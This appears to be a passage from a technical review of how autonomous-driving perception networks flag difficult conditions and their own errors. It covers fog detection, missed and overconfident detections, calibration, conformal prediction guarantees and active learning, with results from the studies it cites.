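The scores above 99% may overstate how well density recognises difficult conditions. Images from the Indian Driving Dataset, A2D2 and ACDC also come from different cameras, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why the scores for these datasets are slightly higher than for artificial rain. A monitor that responds to the camera could flag every image after a manufacturer changes camera supplier, even if the network still works well.

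Results also depend on which features the density is estimated from. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) applied a nearest-neighbour method to the segmentation network DeepLabV3+. The method's AUROC was only 57% for thick artificial fog and 42% for artificial rain. Both figures were about 100% when they used a normalizing flow to estimate the density of features from Grounding DINO, a foundation model trained on images and text.

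Keser and colleagues also checked whether density predicts errors. They ranked images from the Indian Driving Dataset by how closely they resembled Cityscapes and kept the top quarter. For one DeepLabV3+ network, mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels averaged over the classes, rose from 43.6 to 49.4. The gain is modest, given that the filter discarded three-quarters of the images.

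A single density score per image also works poorly for finding small problems. When Schmidt and colleagues covered part of the image with a white box, they always detected boxes larger than about 12% of the image but could not reliably detect those below 0.7%. At the full Cityscapes resolution, 0.7% is about 14,700 pixels, far more than a small box lying on the road covers at stopping distance. Density can therefore supplement the uncertainty estimates for individual objects but not replace them.

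Other methods calculate density for smaller units. *SAFe*, for example, calculates it for each location in the image. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses feature density to adjust the confidence of a detector of three-dimensional objects. This helped when the images were corrupted and when a detector was moved from Boston data to Singapore data. The evidence is less favourable for uncertainty about individual pixels. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested several single-pass methods, including one based on feature density, as the time of day and weather changed gradually. Most were less well calibrated than ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

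### Light fog and thick fog

Fog was the one shift that density often missed. The test images come from Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made by adding fog to clear photographs. For each pixel, the program mixes the original colour $R$ with the colour of the foggy light $L$:

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta \ell}$$

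Here $\ell$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. Visibility, the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, is $2.996/\beta$. A car 50 metres away keeps 78% of its original colour when $\beta = 0.005$ and 37% when $\beta = 0.02$.

Schmidt and colleagues measured detection with the Gaussian mixture and the segmentation accuracy of both networks at three levels of fog:

| $\beta$ | Visibility | FPR95 | AUROC | Prior2Former mean IoU | U3HS mean IoU |
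|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 84.3% | 67.8% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 44.8% | 87.2% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 7.0% | 98.5% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The overall AUROC of 84.5% for fog is the average of these three levels, and it is low mainly because of the light fog. Thick fog was easy to detect and also did more harm, lowering both networks' mean IoU by about 7 points compared with the lightest fog. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that detection improves as the fog becomes more harmful, and that light fog is hardly a corner case because it still resembles the training data.

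This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The reported correlations between detection and accuracy reach 0.99, but each uses only three points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.97 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Thickening fog would also make almost any measure rise or fall steadily, whether or not density tracks the errors.

Other networks lose accuracy at different rates. Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) compared DeepLabV3+ with SegFormer, a transformer, in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*. In clear weather, DeepLabV3+ tended to give the better uncertainty estimates. But in the thickest fog, the mean IoU of its smallest version fell from 74.3 to 56.8, while that of a medium-sized SegFormer fell from 75.9 to 64.1. The larger SegFormers also stayed better calibrated, so testing only in clear weather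 could have favoured the network that does worse in fog.

In fog, a network's uncertainty may still identify the pixels it is most likely to get wrong, even if its average uncertainty does not reveal the fog. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that fog reduced accuracy and calibration but hardly changed how well pixel uncertainty identified misclassified pixels. Landgraf and Ulrich's version of this measure counts a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the median for its own image, so an overall rise in uncertainty does not affect the measure.

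### Lost cargo in fog

Fog and unfamiliar objects can occur together, so Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found. The table shows per-pixel AP and FPR95 for detecting the obstacles.

| Fog | U3HS AP | U3HS FPR95 | Prior2Former AP | Prior2Former FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 |
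| $\beta = 0.02$ | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 |

Prior2Former held up well, and its AP rose by three points. U3HS got worse, with its FPR95 jumping from 26.1% to 45.4% in the lightest fog, then falling slightly as the fog thickened. Fog too thin for density to detect reliably therefore produced many more false alarms in one of the two networks. This weakens the argument, based on segmentation accuracy for known classes, that light fog is harmless.

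It is unclear why Prior2Former improved. Fog affects nearby objects least, and an obstacle 10 metres away keeps 82% of its colour even at the thickest fog level. The fog may also hide distant details that would otherwise cause false alarms.

These scores do not show whether a fixed threshold would still work. Prior2Former's average uncertainty tended to rise on foggy Cityscapes images, with an AUROC of 66.0%. If the same happens here, a threshold chosen in clear weather would flag more of the ordinary road in fog, even though the ranking is as good as before.

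### What simulated fog cannot show

Adding fog to a clear photograph leaves the street, the objects and the labels the same, so any change in the result comes from the fog. However, the formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the light is the same across the scene, which Sakaridis and colleagues say generally holds only by day. So it does not reproduce drifting banks of fog, or headlights and street lamps glowing in fog at night. The thickest level still leaves 150 metres of visibility. Drivers also meet fog with only 50 metres of visibility, which would need a $\beta$ of about 0.06.

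The formula also requires the distance to every pixel. Cityscapes estimates this from two cameras, which leaves gaps and errors that Sakaridis and colleagues had to repair. *SynFog* (2024) notes that holes and breaks remain visible in the foggy images. A detector could learn to recognise these flaws, or they could make a network uncertain, and neither would happen in real fog. The traffic is also unrealistic, because there was no fog when the photographs were taken and drivers had no reason to slow down or switch on their fog lights.

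Tests with rain suggest that these differences matter. Keser and colleagues' best detectors had an FPR95 of 0% on artificial rain that included drops on the lens, but about 35% on real rain in ACDC. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) found that older methods of simulating rain left segmentation almost as accurate as in clear weather, which makes them a weak test of robustness.

A test track is a compromise between simulation and waiting for bad weather. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drove by day and at night towards a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a track that can produce rain at 64 millimetres an hour. They ran five instance segmentation networks on the images, including Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former. For each object, they multiplied the network's confidence by the IoU and calculated the greatest distance at which the result was likely to stay above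 a chosen threshold.

In one of their examples, a box detector's reliable range for the car was much shorter in rain than in clear daylight. They did not test whether an uncertainty score would have indicated this. The 1,231 images have masks and exact distances, so running dropout or an evidential network on them would show whether uncertainty rises before the network stops detecting the pedestrian.

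## Which corner cases does uncertainty miss?

Uncertainty-based detection misses two kinds of corner cases. The network may predict nothing for an object, which leaves no prediction to score, or it may assign the object the wrong class with high confidence.

### Objects without a prediction

Heidecker and colleagues counted missed objects in their 2024 study, although none of their five categories includes them. The table compares these counts with the false detections. Percentages are shares of all labelled objects.

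| | No dropout, no duplicate removal | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, missed | 14,565 (40%) | 6,441 (18%) | 5,926 (16%) |
| COCO, false detections | 13,057 | 37,675 | 42,935 |
| NuImages, missed | 58,349 (43%) | 18,542 (14%) | 14,765 (11%) |
| NuImages, false detections | 28,408 | 63,025 | 76,434 |

With 10 passes, the network misses 6,441 objects on COCO and 18,542 on NuImages, more than the three kinds of corner case combined (6,116 and 17,223). Even a perfect classifier of detections would therefore find fewer than half of the objects that the network mislabels, misplaces or misses.

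The count also treats an object as found when its box is badly placed or mislabelled, as long as the IoU is at least 0.1. Under the usual rule, which requires the right class and an IoU above 0.5, the network with 10 passes missed 12,557 objects on COCO (35%) and 35,765 on NuImages (26%).

Increasing the number of passes from 10 to 100 added about ten false detections for each object no longer missed on COCO, and between three and four on NuImages.

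The drop from the first column to the second is much larger, but we can infer little about dropout from it because the first column is for a Mask R-CNN without duplicate removal. Mask R-CNN keeps a limited number of boxes per image, so duplicate boxes around a large car may have displaced boxes around smaller objects. An ordinary Mask R-CNN, which removes duplicates, was slightly more accurate than the dropout version in the Kassel group's 2023 tests, so it probably misses far fewer objects than the network in the first column.

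Some missed objects are also confident errors. Suppose the network gives the proposed box around a pedestrian a score of 0.97 for "background" in every pass. It discards the box each time, and its output is the same as for an empty pavement.

Missed objects seem to become the main problem when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a test in which a detector trained on NuImages was run on another driving dataset, and most of its errors were missed objects.

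A network can show uncertainty even when it fails to draw a box around an object. In an experiment in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), the baseline model never detected animals standing in front of the car, but the epistemic uncertainty for those frames was high. Measuring uncertainty over the whole image can therefore reveal some objects that measuring it only for detections would miss.

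### Wrong with high confidence

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of classifier becomes almost certain about inputs that are extreme enough. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

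Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, and the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. Unless two classes have identical $v_k$, the gap between their logits almost always grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax score of the leading class approaches 1. If the gap between two classes is $0.2\alpha$, for example, the leading class scores 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$.

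Temperature scaling does not solve this, because dividing all the logits by 10 still lets the network reach the same certainty at $\alpha = 500$.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. It also doesn't cover the attention layers of Mask2Former, which are not piecewise linear. The theorem does show that nothing in a ReLU network's design makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar. By contrast, a radial basis function network's outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, so it gives every class nearly the same score when all those examples are far away.

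A network trained on the Cityscapes classes, which include no animals, might label a deer facing the car as a "person" because the deer looks narrow and upright from the front. The scores could stay between 0.94 and 0.96 in all 100 passes. The boxes and masks would hardly vary either, because the deer stands out clearly against the road. By every criterion in the 2024 study, this would look like an excellent detection of a pedestrian.

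Dropout may not reveal such an error, because each thinned network is itself a ReLU network and can be just as overconfident.

According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a detector may still miss an object of an unknown kind or report it as a known class with an overconfident score. Nekrasov and colleagues also note that networks often assign known classes to unknown objects.

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to add noise images to the training data and train the network to give every class the same score on them. A stronger version searches around each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident and trains on that. This training lowered the network's confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets. But the tests used small pictures of single objects, and a deer in a street scene is much closer to the training data than noise is.

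### Tracking objects through a video

An object that the network misses in one frame may have been easy to detect a moment earlier. Maag and colleagues (2020) matched detections across frames without another neural network. Their program shifts each mask by the object's last movement, then matches it to a mask of the same class that overlaps it or has a nearby centre. If an object disappears briefly, the program fits a line through the object's earlier positions to predict where it should reappear.

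The resulting tracks helped identify false detections for both Mask R-CNN and YOLACT, a faster but less accurate instance segmentation network. The method could also estimate a detection's IoU, explaining up to 87% of the variation for Mask R-CNN. This helps with confident errors because the method doesn't judge a detection by its score alone. But a deer that moves smoothly and keeps its shape would still look consistent. The method also cannot find objects that the network did not predict.

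*False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, 2021) added a step that creates the missing predictions. If a tracked object disappears, the program moves its last mask to the position predicted from its earlier positions. A car centred at pixels 400, 410 and 420 in the last three frames would get a new mask centred at 430. The program does this for at most ten frames, or one second of video, and skips a new mask if it almost exactly matches an existing one. *U-SEG* also used earlier frames, but to measure disagreement.

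On KITTI, this added 11,787 masks to Mask R-CNN's 19,239. About two-thirds of the combined set had an IoU below 0.5 with any real object, so a classifier then filters out false masks. It uses each object's size, shape, movement, occlusion, average score and estimated distance over several frames, and its AUROC was 99.0%.

Maag compared the whole system with an ordinary score threshold by the area under the precision-recall curve:

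| Network and videos | Score threshold | New masks and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, KITTI | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| YOLACT, KITTI | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| Mask R-CNN, pedestrian areas | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| YOLACT, pedestrian areas | 62.3% | 63.7% |

The gains are small, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the new masks from that of the filter, which had already improved results on its own in the 2020 study. Other figures suggest the new masks contributed little for Mask R-CNN. Of the 219 objects in the KITTI videos, the number tracked for at least 80% of their frames rose from 204 to 205. For YOLACT, which left more gaps, that number rose from 124 to 129.

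The evaluation also excludes objects that the network never found and the frames before an object's first detection. These made up as much as 2.19% of the labelled objects for Mask R-CNN and 17.62% for YOLACT. Maag left them out because the method has no earlier mask to move, but they include some of the most dangerous cases, such as when a child runs out from behind a van and the network misses them from the start.

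### Looking for overlooked people in the pixel scores

In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) looked for objects the network had missed, using the class scores of individual pixels. In the street images of Cityscapes, road pixels outnumber person pixels by about 25 to 1, so a network that is unsure about a pixel tends to choose the more common class.

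The usual rule selects the class with the highest score $p(y \mid x)$. The maximum likelihood rule first divides each score by how often the class occurs at that position in the training images:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a pixel scores 0.70 for "road" and 0.10 for "person", and 60% of training images show road at that position while 1% show a person. Dividing each score by the class's frequency gives 1.2 for "road" and 10 for "person", so the label changes to "person". In effect, the rule gives a mistake more weight when the true class is rarer.

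On Cityscapes, the maximum likelihood rule left far fewer people completely undetected, but it also produced more false detections. Rottmann and colleagues suggest using its output as a map of places where the network may have overlooked someone. A driving system could compare this map with the usual labels and check the places where only the maximum likelihood rule finds a person.

In *MetaFusion*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) measured the trade-off between missed examples and false positives on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained ten networks, each with 90% of the examples of a different class removed. On average, the usual rule missed 611 of the 1,000 test images of the rare class and produced 39 false positives. The maximum likelihood rule missed 271 but produced 432 false positives.

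*MetaFusion* then filters the additional detections. It keeps the usual labels wherever the two rules detect the same person. Where only the maximum likelihood rule detects one, a classifier uses the region's uncertainty, shape and surroundings to determine whether to keep it. On Cityscapes, this gave a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than changing the class weights alone.

The approach works only for classes the network was trained to recognize, so it cannot detect a deer if there is no class for animals. It also requires some uncertainty in the network's scores. If the pixel above had scored 0.99 for "road" and 0.001 for "person", the ratios would be 1.65 and 0.1, and the approach would miss the pedestrian. Because it treats each connected patch as one object, it can also miss a pedestrian who touches another in the image. Mask R-CNN predicts pixel values only inside its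 boxes, so a vehicle using it would also have to run a semantic segmentation network.

### Predicting that something is missing

Newer monitors predict misses from a detector's internal features, which exist even when the detector outputs no box. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) averaged the features of four backbone layers over the image and trained a small network to predict whether the detector had missed at least one object. They tested it on Faster R-CNN, the box detector that Mask R-CNN extends, and on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The table compares its AUROC for recognising images with a miss with that of a monitor that uses only the detector's confidence scores.

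| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Internal features (LFA) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 70.1% | 71.6% |

The advantage of internal features almost disappears on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting than KITTI. Internal features therefore seem most useful in fairly uniform conditions, but drivers most need warnings when conditions vary.

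Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared a detector's features with those of DINO, a foundation model. They trained two encoders to give outputs that point in similar directions when the detector finds every person in an image and in different directions when it misses someone. On COCO, this monitor detected misses with an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 52.5% to 54.3% for three methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. Most of the misses apparently had little to do with unfamiliarity, so looking for unfamiliar images would not have caught them.

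The comparison is uneven because only the new monitor trained on labelled misses, but it also beat a version that used the same labels with DINO features alone. When the monitor rejected images at a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of people detected in the remaining images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. In rain, snow and fog, it rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor does not find the people the detector missed, and a moving car cannot simply discard the image in front of it.

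In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether a monitor could recognise when a lidar detector had missed an object in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score had an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to have a very high score. A monitor using the detector's internal features reached 68.6% with a single frame and 70.4% with four consecutive frames. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one, which meant about 3,870 false alarms and 872 correct ones.

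Unlike the earlier methods, these monitors need neither a previous detection of the object nor a class score at its position. But the three studies tested box detectors, not instance segmentation networks. The alarm also applies to a whole frame, so it indicates that an object was probably missed but not where it is. The maximum likelihood map can show the location of a pedestrian missed from the first frame onward, if the pixel scores still contain some sign of a person.

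## Can the scores be read as probabilities or carry a guarantee?

AUROC and FPR95 measure ranking, which is enough for choosing the most suspicious images. A vehicle that has to choose between braking and driving on also needs the probability that a detection is real. If the network reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.3, such detections might be real 30% of the time or only 3%. Calibration is meant to make the scores match these frequencies. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set that contains the truth with a chosen probability.

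### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so about 80 of 100 detections that each score 0.8 should be correct. A developer can check this with a reliability diagram, made by sorting labelled detections into bins by score and drawing a bar for each bin, as high as its share of correct detections. If the network is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal mean the network is overconfident.

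Suppose one bin has 300 detections with an average score of 0.9, and 240 of them are correct. Another has 100 detections with an average score of 0.6, and 58 of them are correct. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.02, so the maximum calibration error is 0.10. The average gap is 0.08 if each bin is weighted by its number of detections, or 0.06 if all bins count equally.

Scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not separate correct detections from incorrect ones. This happens, for example, if 60% of a network's detections are correct and it scores all of them 0.6.

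### Why instance segmentation is harder to calibrate

In instance segmentation, a detection can have the right class but a wrong box or mask, so whether it counts as correct depends on the IoU required. In *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022) measured the calibration error of Mask R-CNN's boxes on Cityscapes at two IoU thresholds. It was 10.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and 29.5% at 0.75. The scores were the same in both cases, so they cannot be the right probabilities for both thresholds.

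*Beyond Classification* (2023) describes another option, in which the score should equal the expected IoU. The ideal score for a box with an IoU of 0.67 would then be 0.67. If the score instead indicated a match, the ideal score for the same box would be 1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0 at a threshold of 0.75.

The mask's pixel probabilities need their own calibration. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Küppers and colleagues found a pixel calibration error of 7.1% on Cityscapes and 22.0% on COCO. They also found that Mask R-CNN's box scores for pedestrians on Cityscapes were too high at every level, and that the error grew towards the sides of the image, where a person about to cross may first appear.

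Siddiqui and colleagues use repeated predictions to combine two of these aspects in one score. They multiply the share of passes that find an object by the average IoU of its outlines with their median outline. An object found in 60 of 100 passes with an average IoU of 0.9 scores 0.54. This score was better calibrated than either number alone, but they tested it only on their network for compact shapes.

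None of these scores covers objects the network misses. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so there is nothing to calibrate. A planner may need that probability more than any other, since a safe path depends on whether the road ahead is clear.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

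$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the scores more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Logits of 3, 1 and 1 give the leading class 0.79 at $T = 1$, 0.58 at $T = 2$ and 0.96 at $T = 0.5$. A developer chooses the $T$ that gives the true classes the highest likelihood on labelled images that the network did not train on.

Heidecker and colleagues (2023) applied this to the class head of Mask R-CNN, using about 4,000 COCO images held out of training. The maximum calibration error fell from 0.176 to 0.109 and the average error from 0.083 to 0.055. In the worst bin, the scores were still off by 11 percentage points. If that bin were around 0.8 and the network were overconfident there, only 69% of those detections would be right.

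Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change their order, so an object labelled "truck" keeps that label. It can, however, change how different objects rank by top score. Logits of 3, 1 and 1 give a higher top score than logits of 2, 0.8 and −5 at $T = 1$ (0.79 against 0.77), but a lower one at $T = 2$ (0.58 against 0.63). This reordering may partly explain why calibration raised the original network's mAP by 0.5 points for boxes and 0.4 for masks.

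A single temperature cannot correct an error that varies across the image, and it leaves the box coordinates and mask probabilities unchanged. Küppers and colleagues got larger improvements with logistic calibration, which fits both a slope and a shift for each class. It reduced the box error on Cityscapes from 10.8% to 3.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 29.5% to 4.4% at 0.75. It needs a separate fit for each threshold, so the developer must decide beforehand what counts as a correct detection.

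Such corrections after training can work better than training a network to be calibrated. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Kuzucu et al., 2026) found that a simple correction curve beat a detector trained for calibration by more than 7 percentage points on COCO.

If a network labels a deer "person" with a score of 0.95, calibration does little to correct that score. If the calibration images contain no deer, the fit depends entirely on other objects. Even if 95% of all detections with that score are correct, the network can still mislabel every deer among them.

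### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses labelled images that the network has not trained on. It measures how large the network's errors usually are and adds a margin to new predictions, without changing the scores.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled cars and measures how far the network misplaces the right edge of each. The developer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 12 pixels. If the network puts the right edge of a new car at pixel 400, the method reports a range from 388 to 412. The new car's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%. In general, with $n$ calibration examples and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position

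$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This works for any network, however inaccurate, because a worse network simply gets wider margins. For classes, the same procedure gives a set of labels, such as "truck or bus".

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to all four edges of a bounding box. If each edge may fail 10% of the time, at least one of the four may fail up to 40% of the time, so the guarantee for the whole box is 60%. To guarantee 90% for the box, each edge needs a 97.5% guarantee.

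The margins can also depend on the network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, so a blurred car gets a wider margin than a clear one. On KITTI, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged box and the real one from 75.0% to 80.4%. A poor uncertainty estimate would make the margins inefficient but would not break the guarantee.

### A set of masks for one pixel

A margin around a mask can show uncertainty about where the object's border lies, but not about whether a trailer belongs to the truck in front of it. The method in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns several different masks for a pixel that the user selects on an object. It guarantees a minimum probability that at least one of these masks overlaps the real object well.

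The masks come from one network run with different settings. For street scenes, Lu and colleagues used SAM, which proposes three masks per pixel, and tried 21 probability cut-offs for each mask. They ran all 63 settings on labelled calibration pixels and recorded which ones produced a mask with an IoU above 0.8 for each pixel. They then looked for the smallest group of settings such that, for 90% of the pixels, at least one setting in the group succeeded. For example, if there are ten pixels and one setting works on pixels 1 to 7 and another on pixels 5 to 9, neither reaches 90% alone, but together they cover nine of the ten.

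For a new pixel, the program runs only the selected settings and removes masks that are nearly identical. Because this can remove the best mask, it recalculates the IoU threshold $\theta$ that 90% of the calibration pixels reach. The guarantee for the set of masks $C(x)$ and the real mask $y$ is

$$P\left(\max_{\hat{y} \in C(x)} \text{IoU}(y, \hat{y}) \geq \theta\right) \geq 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration pixels. A second version of the method, which splits the calibration pixels into two groups, has a guarantee for any number of pixels.

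Lu and colleagues tested this on cars in Cityscapes, with 105 calibration pixels, 121 test pixels and a target of 90%. The first version reached 84.3% at an IoU of 0.842, and the second reached 89.3% at an IoU of 0.8. The best single setting reached 66.1%. Most sets in their experiments contained three masks or fewer, and ambiguous objects tended to get more masks.

The first version's shortfall could easily be due to chance. With so few pixels, random variation in the calibration and test samples gives a standard error of about four percentage points, or more if several pixels lie on the same car.

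The test chose pixels at random, so a nearby car covering 10,000 pixels was 100 times as likely to be selected as a distant one covering 100. The guarantee therefore applies mostly to large cars, although networks do worst on distant objects. The test also used the labels to ensure that every chosen pixel lay on a car. A vehicle would have to find such pixels itself or query the whole image. It would then have to plan around several masks without knowing which is right, perhaps by avoiding the area that any of them covers.

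If more than 10% of the calibration pixels get no good mask under any setting, the method cannot give a 90% guarantee and returns an error. This is safer than giving an unfounded guarantee, but it means conformal prediction cannot make up for a weak network.

### Does the guarantee cover corner cases?

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are all drawn at random from the same traffic. If the calibration images come from sunny streets and the new one from a foggy road, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, and the calculation above fails.

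The guarantee can also fail for rare cases even when the assumption holds, because it is an average over all objects. Suppose ten of 1,000 objects are corner cases. A method that covers 905 ordinary objects and none of the corner cases has 90.5% coverage, so it meets a 90% target.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in a driving simulator. Their monitor takes a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and predicts whether the path would lead to a collision. It uses one of two models that process images and text, Qwen or Cosmos. The table shows the share of collision paths caught, with a target of 90%.

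| Threshold | Qwen | Cosmos | False alarms on safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by safe and unsafe paths, adapted to the scene | 70.9% | 66.7% | 15.4% and 11.9% |
| Separate for unsafe paths, same in all scenes | 77.5% | 80.5% | 27.7% and 30.4% |
| Separate for unsafe paths, adapted to the scene | 89.6% | 88.4% | 51.8% and 44.5% |

The shared threshold missed about 30% of collision paths, even though these made up 16% of the test images, which is far more common than most corner cases. In theory, a separate threshold should have caught 90% of collision paths without adapting to the scene. It probably fell short because the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration. Giving more weight to similar scenes raised detection to nearly 90%, but the monitor then raised an alarm on about half of the safe paths.

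Ries and colleagues tested their box margins on *CODA*, the dataset of road corner cases, with a detector trained on ordinary driving images. Coverage was 69% to 72%, above the guaranteed 60%. However, they also calibrated on *CODA*, so the calibration and test images were alike. They also used only the eight classes the detector already knew, which left out the unfamiliar objects.

### Separate guarantees for different conditions

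One remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* applies a related method, conformal risk control, to the confidence threshold of a box detector. It selects the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per calibration image. The second term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the new image. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the calibration images may have an average miss rate of at most 19.2%.

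This guarantee covers objects that the detector misses, which box margins do not. But a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector never found 11% to 18% of objects at any usable threshold, so no threshold could guarantee a miss rate below that. The car would also have to recognise the current conditions to choose the right threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators in the study could not reliably identify fog.

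Separate calibration needs enough labelled examples of each condition or class. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine examples and a 99% guarantee at least 99, because with fewer the threshold would fall beyond the end of the ranked list of calibration scores. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class for stable results. If a deer appears once in 500,000 kilometres, collecting 1,000 encounters would take 500 million kilometres of driving. Separate calibration is impossible for kinds of object that nobody has anticipated, because they have no class to calibrate.

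Marques and colleagues note that finite data cannot provide a guarantee for every individual scene without further assumptions. Other methods try to correct for differences between the calibration images and new ones. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) does this using unlabelled images from the new conditions and the network's own guesses at their labels. This reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger, and it was tested only on small images of digits and single objects. Ries and colleagues leave such corrections for road images to future work. These methods could help with a lasting change, such as winter or a new city, because the car can collect many images of it, which it cannot do when a mattress falls off a lorry.

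## What are the flags good for: choosing training data or warning a moving vehicle?

A wrong flag does little harm if it only leads someone to label an ordinary photograph, but it can be dangerous if it makes a car brake on a motorway. The car also has about a second to respond, whereas a data centre can work through last month's recordings overnight.

### Four rounds of training

In active learning, a network's output determines which images people label next. Heidecker and colleagues tried this at the end of their 2024 paper. They divided the NuImages training images into four equal parts and trained Mask R-CNN on the first. They then ran the network on the second part and used their classifier to sort the detections into the five categories. They added every image with at least one corner-case detection to the training set for the next round, and did the same with the third and fourth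 parts.

With each round, the share of true positives on the test images rose and the number of missed objects fell. The final network did better than one trained on all the images, although it was trained on about 6,000 (10%) fewer. NuImages test images contain about nine labelled objects each, so if the unused images contain as many, annotators would have about 55,000 fewer objects to outline.

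The saving is small because the classifier flagged most of the images it screened. If the 6,000 images left out are 10% of the full set, the set has about 60,000. The first 15,000 went into training unfiltered, so the selection rule kept about 87% of the other 45,000.

One reason is that the classifier flags single objects, while the rule keeps an image if it contains any flagged object. With ten passes, the network makes about 12 detections per test image. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary detections, independently of each other, the rule would keep 72% of the images that contain no corner case. At 20%, it would keep 93%. Real corner cases are also common in NuImages, with more than one per test image on average.

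NuImages may also be a poor dataset for demonstrating savings, because its makers selected mostly difficult images and so had already removed much of the dull footage that a filter should discard. The rule might discard more from raw recordings, where a car may follow the same lorry for minutes. Heidecker and colleagues suggest keeping only images with two or more corner cases, which they think could save 30% or more.

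### Would random images have done as well?

The improvement from round to round is weak evidence that the selection helped, because each round added roughly 13,000 images and more images usually help. A fairer test would compare against a network trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. A random 90% of a large dataset would probably give nearly the same result as all of it. The paper reports no such comparison and no repeated runs, and it leaves statistical consistency to future work.

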